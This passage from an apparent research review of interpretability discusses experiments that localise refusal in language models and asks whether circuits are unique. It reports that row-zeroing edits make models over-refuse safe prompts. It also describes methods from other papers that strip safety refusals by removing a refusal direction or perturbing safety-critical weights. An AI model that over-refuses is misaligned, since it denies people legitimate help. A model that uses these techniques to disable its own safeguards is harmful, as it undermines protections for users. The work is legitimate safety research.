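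Eswar and colleagues ran the layer-matched control only for LRP on this model. The claim that IG's rows are also special therefore rests on comparison with the ordinary random selections, which reached 0.384 on hate and 0.298 on crime.

### The better method depends on the model

IG produced more refusals than LRP in nine of the ten cells on the two small Llama models, often by a wide margin. For the adult domain on Llama-3.2-3B, IG raised the refusal rate from 0.034 to 0.774 by zeroing 1% of rows, with no rise in perplexity. LRP reached 0.414 by zeroing 5%. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, each method produced more refusals in five of the ten cells, and LRP had the highest refusal rates for hate and crime on Qwen3-8B, at 0.962 and 0.974.

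On Llama-3.1-8B, the top-ranked rows for LRP and IG also tend to be in different layers. Among LRP's top 1% of rows for hate, 44% were in the last third of the layers and about 9% in the first third. For IG, 40% were in the first third and about 23% in the last. These rankings use the absolute value of the contrastive score, so they include some rows that the edit would never zero. On Qwen3-8B, both methods favoured early layers.

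Eswar and colleagues suggest that the better method is the one that selects rows in the layers where the model computes refusal. On their account, a change in an early layer passes through more of the network and has a bigger effect, which would explain why IG needs fewer rows. Such a change also affects harmless prompts, as in the IG edit for the adult domain. This explanation is plausible, but the layer profiles cover only two of the four models, and neither method was better overall on those two.

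The layer difference shows that on Llama-3.1-8B the two methods found effective edits at different depths, not just different rows within the same few layers.

### What the edits cost

After the hate edits, Llama-3.1-8B refused about 80% of the safe prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, up from about 30%. Across all domains, the attribution edits raised that rate to between 57% and 88%. On Qwen3-8B, which started at 60%, the LRP edits for crime and adult content raised it to 100%. Random edits of Llama-3.1-8B raised it to only 35% to 46%, so most of the over-refusal comes from deleting the chosen rows rather than from deletion in general.

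The edited models still answered the ordinary CAST prompts. The edits made them refuse nearly anything that resembles a harmful request, without making them better at telling a harmful request from a safe one that sounds bad.

Reasoning also got worse. On hate and crime, GSM8K accuracy fell by 0.22 to 0.34 from 0.51, so the model lost about two fifths to two thirds of the problems it could solve. Perplexity barely reflected this damage. It was 13 in each of these cases, two to four points above the intact model. Random edits lowered accuracy even more, by 0.43 to 0.51, so this loss is not specific to refusal rows.

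The damage complicates the interpretation of the experiment, because zeroing rows can push a network into states that never occurred in training, and refusal might be a side effect of that. Eswar and colleagues respond by citing the controls and by saying that the edited models kept their general abilities. The second claim conflicts with the loss of half the arithmetic ability, so the controls are the better answer.

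LRP's medical and legal edits, which zeroed 10% of rows, did much more damage. GSM8K accuracy fell to zero, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 0.68 to about 0.23, roughly the level of guessing among four options. Regardless of their refusal rates, these edits are not useful examples of installed refusal.

Eswar and colleagues attribute this collapse to the domains. They argue that fewer rows had a strong contrastive score for medical and legal prompts (under LRP, about 2% had an absolute score above 0.5, against 6% for hate), so the edit had to remove more rows. That explanation doesn't fit their IG results well, and the choice of attribution method evidently mattered too. IG reached 0.576 on medical and 0.540 on legal with only 1% of rows and a perplexity of 13, though the legal edit still removed most of the model's arithmetic ability.

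### What counted as a refusal

A single classifier judged every response. ProtectAI's *Model Card for distilroberta-base-rejection-v1* describes it as a small language model trained on refusals and normal replies. It was 98.9% accurate on its own test set, but ProtectAI warns that it may do poorly on styles and topics missing from its training data. A damaged model's output might be in such a style.

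Eswar and colleagues raise a more specific problem. They chose the rows using tokens that open a refusal, and the classifier responds to refusal-like wording. A model that had only learned to begin with "Unfortunately" could satisfy both the token criterion and the classifier, even if it went on to help. Xie and colleagues guard against this in their benchmark by counting any substantially helpful response as compliance, even when it opens with an apology.

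In their defence, Eswar and colleagues cite SORRY-Bench, whose 40-odd categories they did not use to choose the rows. The edited Llama-3.1-8B refused 76% to 98% of the benchmark's hate and crime prompts, which they say makes pure mimicry unlikely. But they scored these responses with the same classifier, so the new prompts don't resolve the problem with that classifier.

The random edits weaken the argument further. On SORRY-Bench's crime prompts, LRP's edit scored 0.86, IG's 0.76, and the random one 0.84. On the hate prompts, they scored 0.94, 0.80 and 0.78. Apart from LRP's advantage on hate, the chosen rows did little or no better than random ones. The medical and legal figures are even less reliable. They are all multiples of 0.1, as one would expect if each came from a single category of ten prompts.

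None of this makes the main result an artefact. The classifier read up to 200 tokens of each response, not just the opening, and it gave the layer-matched controls much lower scores on the CAST prompts. Eswar and colleagues say that a judge trained on more varied refusals would be the definitive check.

### Stable rankings can be wrong

Wanda's reproducible but poor ranking suggests that researchers are wrong to trust a ranking because it comes out the same on different data, as they often do. Mean activation is a second example. Its rankings of Llama-3.1-8B's rows from 8 and from 128 sample texts were also almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.994), yet zeroing the 30% of rows it ranked least important raised perplexity to about 140,000, more than a hundred times the figure for LRP or IG. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern.

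With Wanda, perplexity after the 30% cut even rose with more data, from about 197,000 with 8 texts to 360,000 with 128. Switching the texts from Wikipedia to general web pages barely changed Wanda's selection either (a Jaccard overlap of 0.99, against 0.65 for LRP). Wanda's scores depend mostly on the weights, which don't change from one sample to the next, so agreement between samples is weak evidence that the scores are right.

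*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives the extreme case of a method that assigns every feature the same score whatever the model does, so its scores are perfectly stable but carry no information.

*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Wanda, which compares the weights within a row and removes the same share from each row. It was not meant to rank whole rows. The poor results here are for the row-level version that Eswar and colleagues made from it.

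The failure does appear in an experiment from *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, which removed 30% of the structure of Llama-3.2-3B. Selecting by magnitude, by Wanda or at random left the model with about half its original accuracy on a question-answering task and with degenerate text. The best circuit-based selection kept 98.6% of the original accuracy, but another did no better than random selection.

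In the refusal test, zeroing the rows that mean activation ranked highest lowered refusal in the hate domain. Almost none of these rows (0.01%) had a strong contrastive score, compared with several per cent of the top rows under LRP and IG. Eswar and colleagues think refusal fell because some of these rows support it. Checking only whether the ranking was reproducible would not have revealed this problem.

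One method can pick noticeably different rows on different samples and do about equally well. When LRP chose the least important 10% of rows using 8 texts and then 128, the two selections had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.51. Perplexity after zeroing the chosen rows was 143 with 8 texts and 219 with 128, so the smaller sample gave the better selection.

### The claim Eswar and colleagues make

Eswar and colleagues call a selector faithful if zeroing its top-ranked rows is sufficient for the intended effect and the effect is specific to those rows. They do not claim that the rows are necessary or unique, and they describe an edit as "one realization of a sufficient set rather than a unique mechanism". They add that presenting a method's top-ranked rows as *the* mechanism would require evidence of necessity, which they deliberately did not look for.

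The evidence for LRP on Llama-3.1-8B supports this claim well in the hate and crime domains, subject to the reservations about the judge. For the other models, and for IG, the evidence of sufficiency is similar, but the evidence of specificity is more limited.

Their further conclusion, that refusal "lives in a redundant subspace" where many sets of rows suffice, is an inference from the low overlap. They support it with earlier work that reported several independent directions for refusal in a model's activations. The experiment shows that removing either of two quite different sets of compliance-promoting rows has the same result. It doesn't show that the parts that produce a refusal are redundant, because the edits didn't target those parts. The refusal rates alone also can't show whether the rows duplicate one another or each add a little to the same total.

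## First view: a behaviour has one privileged mechanism

The simplest explanation of the refusal result is that refusal has one mechanism and at least one of the two methods misidentified it. This explanation assumes what Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, call the functional anisotropy hypothesis. The hypothesis is that each function of a network has a unique or nearly unique internal mechanism that is structurally privileged over any alternative. They named it in order to argue against it, and they say that researchers rarely state it but often rely on it. Some benchmarks plant a known circuit in a model and score a method by how closely it recovers that circuit. Others reward the smallest circuit that still does the task, which makes most sense if smaller and smaller circuits converge on a single core.

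On this view, the low overlap between the LRP and IG rows comes from estimation error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes estimation error, where an explanation varies with the data, the random seed or the settings, from non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit a system equally well. Eswar and colleagues approximated IG with only 16 steps and chose rows from 64 pairs of prompts per domain, and both choices could have introduced estimation error.

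The consensus selector gives this view mild support. Averaging two noisy measurements of the same thing should produce a better measurement, and the consensus rows beat both methods on crime prompts. But averaging would also help if each method had found different useful rows, and on hate prompts the consensus rows did no better than IG's.

A defender of this view can also accept both sets of rows as genuine. The edits only weakened the opposition to refusal, so a single part of the model could still produce every refusal. Evidence for one refusal mechanism therefore has to come from experiments that interfere with refusal itself.

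### A single direction

The best-known evidence of this kind comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, they studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that controlled refusal. A direction here is a fixed pattern of values across the residual stream that can be stronger or weaker at each token. Removing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

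On these tests the direction was both necessary and sufficient, which is more than Eswar and colleagues claim for either set of rows. Removing it also did little other damage. In the largest model of each family, MMLU and GSM8K scores moved by at most 1.5 points, whereas the row edits for hate and crime reduced Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K accuracy by at least two fifths. An intervention with such a specific effect appears to target the mechanism behind the behaviour.

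Arditi and colleagues are more cautious than their title suggests. They describe the work as "more of an existence proof" and say that the direction might represent something like harm or danger. They also chose the best-performing direction from a set of candidates, one for each layer and token position, which doesn't show that the other candidates were useless. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) has since found that different kinds of refusal have different directions with a shared core.

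The bigger problem for the first view is that many rows in many layers can add to the same direction. In one small model, Arditi and colleagues picked out eight attention heads that wrote strongly to the refusal direction. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) reports that 28% to 48% of upstream components were enough for 88% to 101% of the effect of steering refusal, and that about half of the residual stream's dimensions carried the signal. So refusal can involve one direction and still be spread over many components and dimensions. Two sets of rows with nothing in common could both act on that direction, so its existence doesn't make either set privileged.

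### Small sets of neurons and weights

A mechanism made of a few identifiable parts would be better evidence. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) tied refusal to the 0.1% of a model's MLP neurons whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, that is about 459 of 458,752 neurons. Silencing the selected neurons cut the refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts from 90% to 34% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 87% to 2% in Qwen2.5-7B. Average accuracy on MMLU stayed within a point of normal. The paper reports that refusal fell by more than half in every model, but its table shows smaller falls in two of the eight (84% to 47%, and 90% to 58%).

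Herring and colleagues also ran the procedure on base models, the versions before chat training. In the same late layers, these models had neurons that distinguished harmful from harmless prompts, but silencing those neurons mostly changed what the models talked about. Only 8.5% of the refusal neurons in the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B were also in the base model's set. Herring and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns an existing structure into a sparse "refusal gate". However, seven of the eight base models refused only 2% to 20% of the time, so there was little refusal to remove.

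The evidence that these particular neurons form the gate is weaker than the headline result suggests. Herring and colleagues chose 0.1% because it worked reliably, and they report no comparison with random neurons. In a second test, with neurons chosen from fewer prompts, silencing cut Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from 34% to 5%. The intact Llama-3.2-1B refused 43% of requests in that test and 90% in the other. They attribute this difference to the smaller set of prompts used to find the neurons, but the method of finding neurons can't affect a model in which none are silenced. The concentration of neurons in late layers also isn't specific to refusal. In Llama-3.2-1B, the last three layers held 87% of the top 200 neurons for refusal, 86.5% for naming capital cities and 82.5% for matching verbs to subjects.

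Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, did include a random control. They used five methods to rank the individual weights of Llama3-8B, disturbed the top 1% in each ranking, and measured how many harmful requests got through. With the intact model, 15.3% did. Disturbing a random 1% of the weights barely changed this (15.6%), while four existing methods raised it to between 28.5% and 37.6%, and the researchers' own method raised it to 59.1%. Safety therefore depends on some weights far more than on others. A defender of the single mechanism can argue that all five methods located the same mechanism with varying accuracy, but these figures don't show whether the methods chose the same weights.

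The reported locations don't agree well. Herring and colleagues point to roughly the last tenth of the layers. Qi and colleagues point to the middle layers, especially the value matrices and MLPs, in models that use all their weights on every token. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), which transplanted weights, found that refusal transferred mainly with the MLPs and that layers 8 to 11 repeatedly ranked highest. These studies measured different things in different models, so the disagreement isn't decisive, but nobody can yet cite agreement on one location as evidence for the first view.

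### When the method is to blame

The best case for blaming the method comes from a task unrelated to refusal. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B chooses "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They measured the gap between the scores of the right and wrong verb, using mean ablation, and graded each circuit on two quantities:

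faithfulness = (gap with everything outside the circuit ablated − g₀) ÷ (gap in the intact model − g₀)

completeness = (gap with the circuit itself ablated − g₀) ÷ (gap in the intact model − g₀)

Here g₀ is the gap when every component under study is ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better. If the intact gap is 5 and g₀ is 1, a circuit that gives a gap of 4.8 alone and leaves a gap of 1.2 when removed has a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.05.

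About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both scores. Completeness is the score that bears on uniqueness. If another copy elsewhere in the model could produce the behaviour on its own, ablating the circuit would change little, and completeness would be near 1. A score near 0 rules out such a copy but not every alternative, since Chen and colleagues have found pairs of circuits with little overlap that each pass a similar test.

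Much of this sparsity came from counting the MLP's hidden values (the h_i of the background section) instead of the coordinates of its output, which made Arora and colleagues' circuits about 100 times smaller. They improved the results further by replacing IG with RelP, a relative of LRP that treats nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers and splits credit for a product equally between its factors. RelP beat IG in almost every setting and needed only one backward pass, while IG needed ten. A researcher who had used IG on MLP outputs would have thought the mechanism far more diffuse than it is.

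If the same held for refusal, LRP's rows would be more trustworthy than IG's. We would then expect LRP to consistently outperform IG in the refusal experiment, but it did not.

The first view predicts that independent methods will agree, and Arora and colleagues report an apparent case of this. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They found 257 high-scoring neurons for one such question and sorted 23 of them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups matched those that other researchers had found in a different model with a different tool, and steering changed the model's top answer for five of the six. The two results were only partly independent, because Arora and colleagues picked the 23 neurons by hand after the earlier categories had been published.

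### Stricter tests as a reply to non-uniqueness

When researchers find several different circuits for one behaviour, defenders of the single-mechanism view can reply that the test was too easy. Some of the best support for this reply comes from the critics' own data. Chen and colleagues ran a circuit-finding method repeatedly on a standard task, in which a model must work out which of two named people receives something. When the method only had to get the right name, the least similar pair of circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 0.064. When it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap rose to 0.340. On a second task it rose from 0.109 to 0.344. The stricter circuits were larger, which increases the overlap expected by chance, but on the first task they contained only about 1.5% of the connections, so chance would produce an overlap below 0.01.

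Chen and colleagues reply that the stricter target makes the method keep connections unrelated to the task. They may be right, but their explanation implies that the apparent number of mechanisms depends on what a circuit has to reproduce.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed a much harsher test. They split the weight matrices of a small language model (67 million parameters) into simple pieces that add up to approximately the original weights, with a remainder making up the difference. For each prompt, every piece gets an importance g between 0 and 1, and the test multiplies the piece by a mask:

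m = g + (1 − g) × r, with r between 0 and 1

A piece with an importance of 1 always stays fully on. A piece with an importance of 0 can be anywhere from off to on, depending on r. Ordinary ablation sets r to 0 for every piece, which switches off all the unimportant pieces at once, so it tests only one combination. In adversarial masking, an optimiser searches for the values of r that do the most damage. If the pieces labelled unimportant really are unimportant, no combination of them should matter.

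Ordinary ablation and adversarial masking give different results when pieces cancel each other out. If one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, switching off both changes nothing, so an account that omits both would pass ordinary ablation. Switching off only one changes the score by 5, and an adversarially chosen mask can do this.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to the prompt "The princess lost", where the intact model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They looked for the smallest set of pieces that would preserve the prediction, once under ordinary masking and once under random and adversarial masking.

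| How the test treats the other pieces | 6-piece account | 150-piece account |
|---|---|---|
| All off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random settings | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial settings | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

*Probability of "her" after "The princess lost", from Bushnaq and colleagues.*

Some of the six pieces carry the femaleness of "princess" forward, and others detect the verb and favour a pronoun. They also work for "The lady lost". But they make the model more confident than it normally is, because they leave out competing computations that favour other words. The adversarial mask can switch those computations back on, and the six pieces can't suppress them. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same flaw probably affects a large share of published circuits. If they are right, some rival circuits may be partial accounts of one larger mechanism.

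This is the best defence of the first view, but in both examples the stricter test led to larger circuits, from 6 pieces to 150 in one and from about 320 connections to about 500 in the other. The whole model passes every such test and is the only circuit of its size. A test strict enough to guarantee a unique circuit could therefore select one so large that it no longer shows where in the model the behaviour is located.

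It is also unclear how strict the test should be. Bushnaq and colleagues had an adversary attack their full decomposition and measured how far the output diverged from the original model's, with 0 meaning identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. They don't think complete robustness is desirable. If 100 idle circuits each add or subtract 0.01, for a total near zero, an adversary that turns off the 50 negative ones shifts the output by 0.5, although the model wasn't really using any of them. A strict enough test would therefore reject accounts that most people would consider correct.

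The method's results also varied between runs. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated it with different random seeds, the average similarity between each piece and its closest match in another run was 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match and untrained pieces score 0.01. They suspect that there may be "an entire space" of equally faithful decompositions, so they don't expect their method, the strictest of these tests, to find a single mechanism.

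The reply also doesn't transfer directly to the refusal experiment. Adversarial masking tests the claim that everything outside a circuit is irrelevant, which Eswar and colleagues never claimed about the rows they didn't edit. Their two edits could both be sufficient even if neither set of rows would pass that test as a circuit.

### Small size, large effects and random controls

Researchers often offer three kinds of evidence that they have found the mechanism: the set of parameters is small, changing it has a large effect, and changing a random set of the same size has no effect. None of these shows that the mechanism is the only one.

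*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines several grades of minimality for circuits. A circuit is locally minimal if removing any single part breaks it. The paper gives an example of a locally minimal circuit with three parts that still works when two of them are removed together, which could happen if those two cancel each other. The strongest grade requires that no smaller circuit exists, but several circuits can tie for smallest. For example, if an output needs only A or B, the circuit containing just A and the circuit containing just B are equally small.

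*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions when several pathways each suffice. With two such pathways, A and B, removing each alone and then both together would show that the output depends on "A or B". A defender of the first view could accept "A or B" as the unique description, but would have to give up the claim that any one part is *the* mechanism.

If editing a set of parameters has a large effect, the model depends on that set or the set was suppressing something. The effect doesn't show whether editing a different set would work as well. For hate, the IG edit did as well as the LRP edit with different rows, so someone who had seen only the LRP edit might have wrongly concluded that it had found the one place responsible.

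Random controls fail because effective sets are rare, but this doesn't show that only one effective set exists. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 parts out of 100. If 1,000 of those choices worked, a random draw would still find one only about once in 75,000 tries, and three random controls would almost certainly all fail. In Qi and colleagues' experiments on Llama3-8B, all five rankings beat the random one, so beating a random control did not single out one ranking. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) says that a typical circuit experiment establishes "an intervention effect for the chosen ablation, not yet a unique localisation".

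### What would count against the view

If a behaviour has one mechanism, independent searches should converge on it as methods and tests improve. The rise in overlap from 0.064 to 0.340 is a step in that direction, but the two circuits still share only about a third of their combined connections. If circuits continued to differ this much after passing tests of the full output, completeness and adversarial masking, that would be strong evidence against the view. Defenders would have to say beforehand which tests are strict enough, because otherwise they could dismiss every rival circuit by asking for a harder test. Yavuz found that more than one group of neurons can be sufficient for an answer, but that alternatives were less common when the model was confident, which slightly supports the view.

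A more direct test for the refusal rows is to zero only the rows that LRP and IG share, and then to zero each set without them. Two sets of equal size with a Jaccard overlap of 3% to 6% share about 6% to 11% of their rows. If LRP and IG are noisy readings of one mechanism, those shared rows should matter most, and zeroing them alone should produce much of the rise in refusal. If each set raises refusal just as much without the shared rows, then no common core of rows explains why both methods work.

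## Second view: many sets suffice and none is privileged

A model may contain many sets of parts that account for a behaviour equally well. If so, searches for a mechanism might never converge, however much the methods improve. On this view, LRP and IG each found one of many sets of rows that raise refusal, and neither set is the real one. The best evidence comes from studies of other behaviours, in which researchers have listed every possible explanation of some very small networks and have searched language models for a second circuit after finding a first.

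### Identifiability

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data of the right kind would narrow it down to one value. Suppose we want to know two numbers but can only observe their sum. If the sum is 10, the numbers could be 3 and 7 or 4 and 6, and measuring the sum more precisely doesn't help. We would need a different observation, such as their difference.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask whether explanations of neural networks have the same problem. They distinguish two strategies. A circuit-first researcher looks for a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour, then works out what that part computes. An algorithm-first researcher proposes an algorithm, then looks for places in the network that behave like its intermediate steps.

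A toy network for XOR shows how a circuit-first search can go wrong. XOR takes two inputs, a and b, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The network has four hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(a + b)

h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1)

h3 = ReLU(a − b)

h4 = ReLU(b − a)

It answers 1 if h1 − 2·h2 + h3 + h4 is above 0.5.

| a | b | h1 − 2·h2 | h3 + h4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
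| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we keep only h1 and h2 and zero the other two neurons, the network still gets all four cases right. The same is true if we keep only h3 and h4. These two circuits are the same size, share no neurons, and compute XOR differently. The first counts the inputs that are on, while the second checks whether one input is larger than the other. In all, 6 of the 16 subsets of neurons get every case right, so we can't pick one by accuracy. We can't pick one by size either, because these two circuits tie for smallest.

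A defender of the single mechanism could say that the true account includes all four neurons, because the network computes XOR twice and adds the results. That is correct here, and a few more ablations would show it. But in a large model, a researcher who has found a small, accurate circuit has no obvious reason to keep looking. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of redundancy overdetermination and distinguishes it from underspecification, where the allowed explanations are so flexible that many of them fit the same data. The remedy for underspecification is to allow fewer explanations.

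### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. In one network that computes XOR, they found 85 circuits that reproduce its behaviour. They found 45,543 valid ways to interpret the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR, or about 536 per circuit. Starting instead from candidate algorithms, they found 159 valid mappings between the algorithms and the network.

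Uniqueness failed at four levels:

- Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour.
- A single circuit had several interpretations.
- Several algorithms matched the same network.
- A single algorithm matched several places in the network.

The network can be interpreted in many ways because a neuron's output is a number, and reading it as a logic gate requires choosing which values count as "on". In the toy network, h1 is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on, and 2 when both are on. It is an OR gate if "on" means above 0.5, and an AND gate if "on" means above 1.5. The rest of the circuit rules out some of these readings, but evidently more than one remains.

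The raw counts probably exaggerate the variety. Four of the six accurate subsets in the toy network each consist of one of the two small circuits plus extra neurons, and few people would call those rival explanations. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, from the same laboratory, notes that many incompatible circuits remained when the researchers required circuits to be minimal as well as faithful.

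Méloux and colleagues found that the number of valid explanations grew with the size of the network. They use this to answer the objection that language models are nothing like a handful of neurons computing XOR, arguing that there is little reason to expect uniqueness to return in larger networks. They also found several circuits in a network trained on images of handwritten digits. A follow-up, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, varied the design of small networks and found that those with wider hidden layers had significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with uniqueness.

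This makes non-uniqueness in large models plausible, but a trend among tiny networks can't establish it. We need evidence from language models.

### Naming the right person

Much of that evidence uses indirect object identification (IOI), a popular task in circuit research. The model has to continue text such as "Friends Jason and Dustin found a necklace at the office. Dustin gave it to". The right answer is Jason, because Dustin is the one giving. In this version of the task the answer is the person named first, while in a second version it is the person named second, as in "Then, Brian and Justin had a long argument. Afterwards Brian said to".

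A circuit gets a prompt right if it gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name, so guessing scores 50%. Because the two versions are mixed equally, always choosing the first name or always choosing the second also scores 50%. To do better, a circuit has to use the fact that one name occurs twice.

### Searching for a different circuit

Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small, an old model with 12 layers. They treated it as a graph of about 32,500 connections between its attention heads, MLPs, input and output. Their search gives every connection an adjustable score for whether to keep it, and improves the scores by gradient descent on a loss with four terms:

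loss = task error + λ_s × size + λ_c × incompleteness + λ_o × overlap

The size term penalises keeping many connections. The incompleteness term penalises a circuit if the rest of the model can still do the task without it. The overlap term penalises connections that earlier circuits already use, which steers the search towards different ones. The λ values set how much each penalty counts.

For IOI, this produced circuit A, with 1,158 connections, and circuit B, with 1,289. Each scored 100% when Chen and colleagues zeroed every connection outside it. The two circuits shared 96 connections, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, though two random sets of those sizes would share only about 46.

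| Task | Accuracy of the two circuits | Overlap in connections | Overlap without the penalty | Overlap in heads and MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% | 64.2% |
| Choosing "herself" or "himself" | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% | 62.1% |
| Choosing "eyes" or "eye" after "these" | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 22.8% | 55.3% |
| Naming variables in Python code | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% | 93.0% |

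*Pairs of circuits in GPT-2 small, from Chen and colleagues. The fourth column compares circuits from a separate pair of searches with different random seeds.*

The last column shows that the circuits differ much more in how they connect components than in which components they use. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to their search, which isn't designed to limit the number of components. Li and Subramani found a similar contrast with a different method. Their circuits of whole heads and MLP blocks were largely the same across examples of a task, but their circuits of individual neurons were not. So whether a mechanism appears unique can depend on how finely a researcher divides the model.

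When Chen and colleagues repeated the search 20 times for IOI, the circuits together used 7,382 different connections, but only 11 appeared in all 20 circuits. They found the same pattern in another small model, Pythia-160M, although its IOI circuits averaged only about 80% accuracy.

Other search methods also gave varying results. ACDC tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. The circuit it found depended on the order in which it visited the heads within a layer. Replacing the names in the prompts changed the circuit that EAP found, even though the names are irrelevant to the task.

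### Circuits and edits

These circuits are sufficient, meaning that each does the task alone with about 96% of the model's connections switched off. Eswar and colleagues' hate edits instead removed at most 2% of the rows and left everything else running. A circuit must keep a working route from input to output (a path set), whereas an edit only has to block every such route (a cut set). Having many circuits for a task therefore doesn't imply that many small edits would change it. If all the circuits shared exactly one connection, cutting it would be the only single cut that stopped them all.

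Yavuz's evidence about edits comes from questions that take two steps. In one, the model has to get from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to the answer, Scar. For each question, he gave 12 neurons the values they have when the question asks only for the first step. This usually changed the answer to the result of that step ("Simba" instead of "Scar"), whereas doing the same to 12 random neurons never did.

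Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question. The full set changed the preferred answer in 28 cases across three models, and in 17 of these, at least two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it on their own. Such disjoint subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's confidence in its answer was lower, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. He chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data and calls the pattern exploratory.

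This result is closer to the refusal experiment than the IOI circuits are, because it shows different small interventions producing the same change in a pretrained model. But all the subsets came from 12 neurons that one procedure had picked, so it doesn't show how much the neurons picked by two procedures would differ.

### A counting argument

Chen and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits for the same behaviour. A model has so many possible circuits that some must have nearly the same effect on the output.

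Suppose a model has 30 connections, which can form about 30 million different circuits of 10. Suppose also that each connection adds a fixed amount to one output score, that every circuit's total lies between −10 and 10, and that differences below 0.01 don't matter. There are then about 2,000 distinguishable totals, so on average about 15,000 circuits share each one. If enough circuits share a total, some of them must have few connections in common.

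The argument weakens quickly as the circuits have to match on more scores. With two scores there are about 4 million combinations, with an average of 7 or 8 circuits for each. With three there are about 8 billion, far more than the number of circuits, so the argument no longer guarantees that any two match. The proof counts one connection for each attention head and MLP, or 156 in GPT-2 small, so its guarantee disappears by the time two circuits must match on both names' scores in 78 prompts (156 scores).

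The proof also assumes that contributions are roughly additive and that the pruned circuits stay close to the full model. Without the second assumption, two circuits could match each other while both differ from the full model. The theorem shows how low-overlap circuits can arise, but the experiments are better evidence that they exist in real models.

### Matching algorithms to language models

The algorithm-first strategy also has a problem in language models. For IOI, a simple algorithm would store one fact, the order of the names, and use it to pick the answer. A researcher can test whether a model works this way by copying the part of its activations that supposedly stores the order from its run on one prompt into its run on another. If the names appear in a different order in the two prompts, the model should switch to the other name. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of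 these swaps that give the predicted answer.

The stored fact may not correspond to particular neurons, so researchers train an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges the activations so that the fact occupies a few known coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task.

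In their experiments, a complicated enough map matched the IOI algorithm to language models with random weights at 100% accuracy. It also matched the algorithm to small trained models that can't do the task, so the map itself evidently produced the match.

Linear maps avoided this, and came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model. This supports the single-mechanism view, because a sensible restriction makes the test informative again. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a variable of this kind non-linearly, which also favours the restriction. But Sutter and colleagues point out that the definition of a match doesn't require linearity. The restriction is an assumption about how models store information, and the test can't justify it.

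### Were the searches rewarded for being different?

A penalty on overlap will produce circuits with little overlap, so Chen and colleagues also ran the search without it. Pairs of circuits then overlapped by about 18% to 26%, and 20 IOI circuits had only 20 connections in common. At the least, random seeds alone produce considerable variety. The pairwise overlaps are still well above chance, so the searches do tend to find some of the same connections.

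The penalty is a fair way to test whether an alternative exists, because one good alternative is enough to refute uniqueness. It can't show how typical such alternatives are, or whether the model uses them.

The shared connections also look more important than you would expect from the low percentages. Eleven connections appeared in all 20 circuits even though the search penalised reuse, whereas 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have none in common. Those 11 connections alone scored over 90% on IOI.

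Chen and colleagues reduced them to three connections that scored 86.7%. These lead from the input to the first MLP, from there to one attention head in the eleventh layer, and from that head to the output. Removing the three from the IOI circuits cut average accuracy to 52.3%, and a search that could not use them never found a circuit above 80%. These results make the three connections a very strong candidate for the core that the first view proposes.

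Chen and colleagues give two reasons for rejecting it. In the intact model, removing any one of the three connections left accuracy at 99.8% or more, so no single connection is necessary. But removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%, so the model depends heavily on the group.

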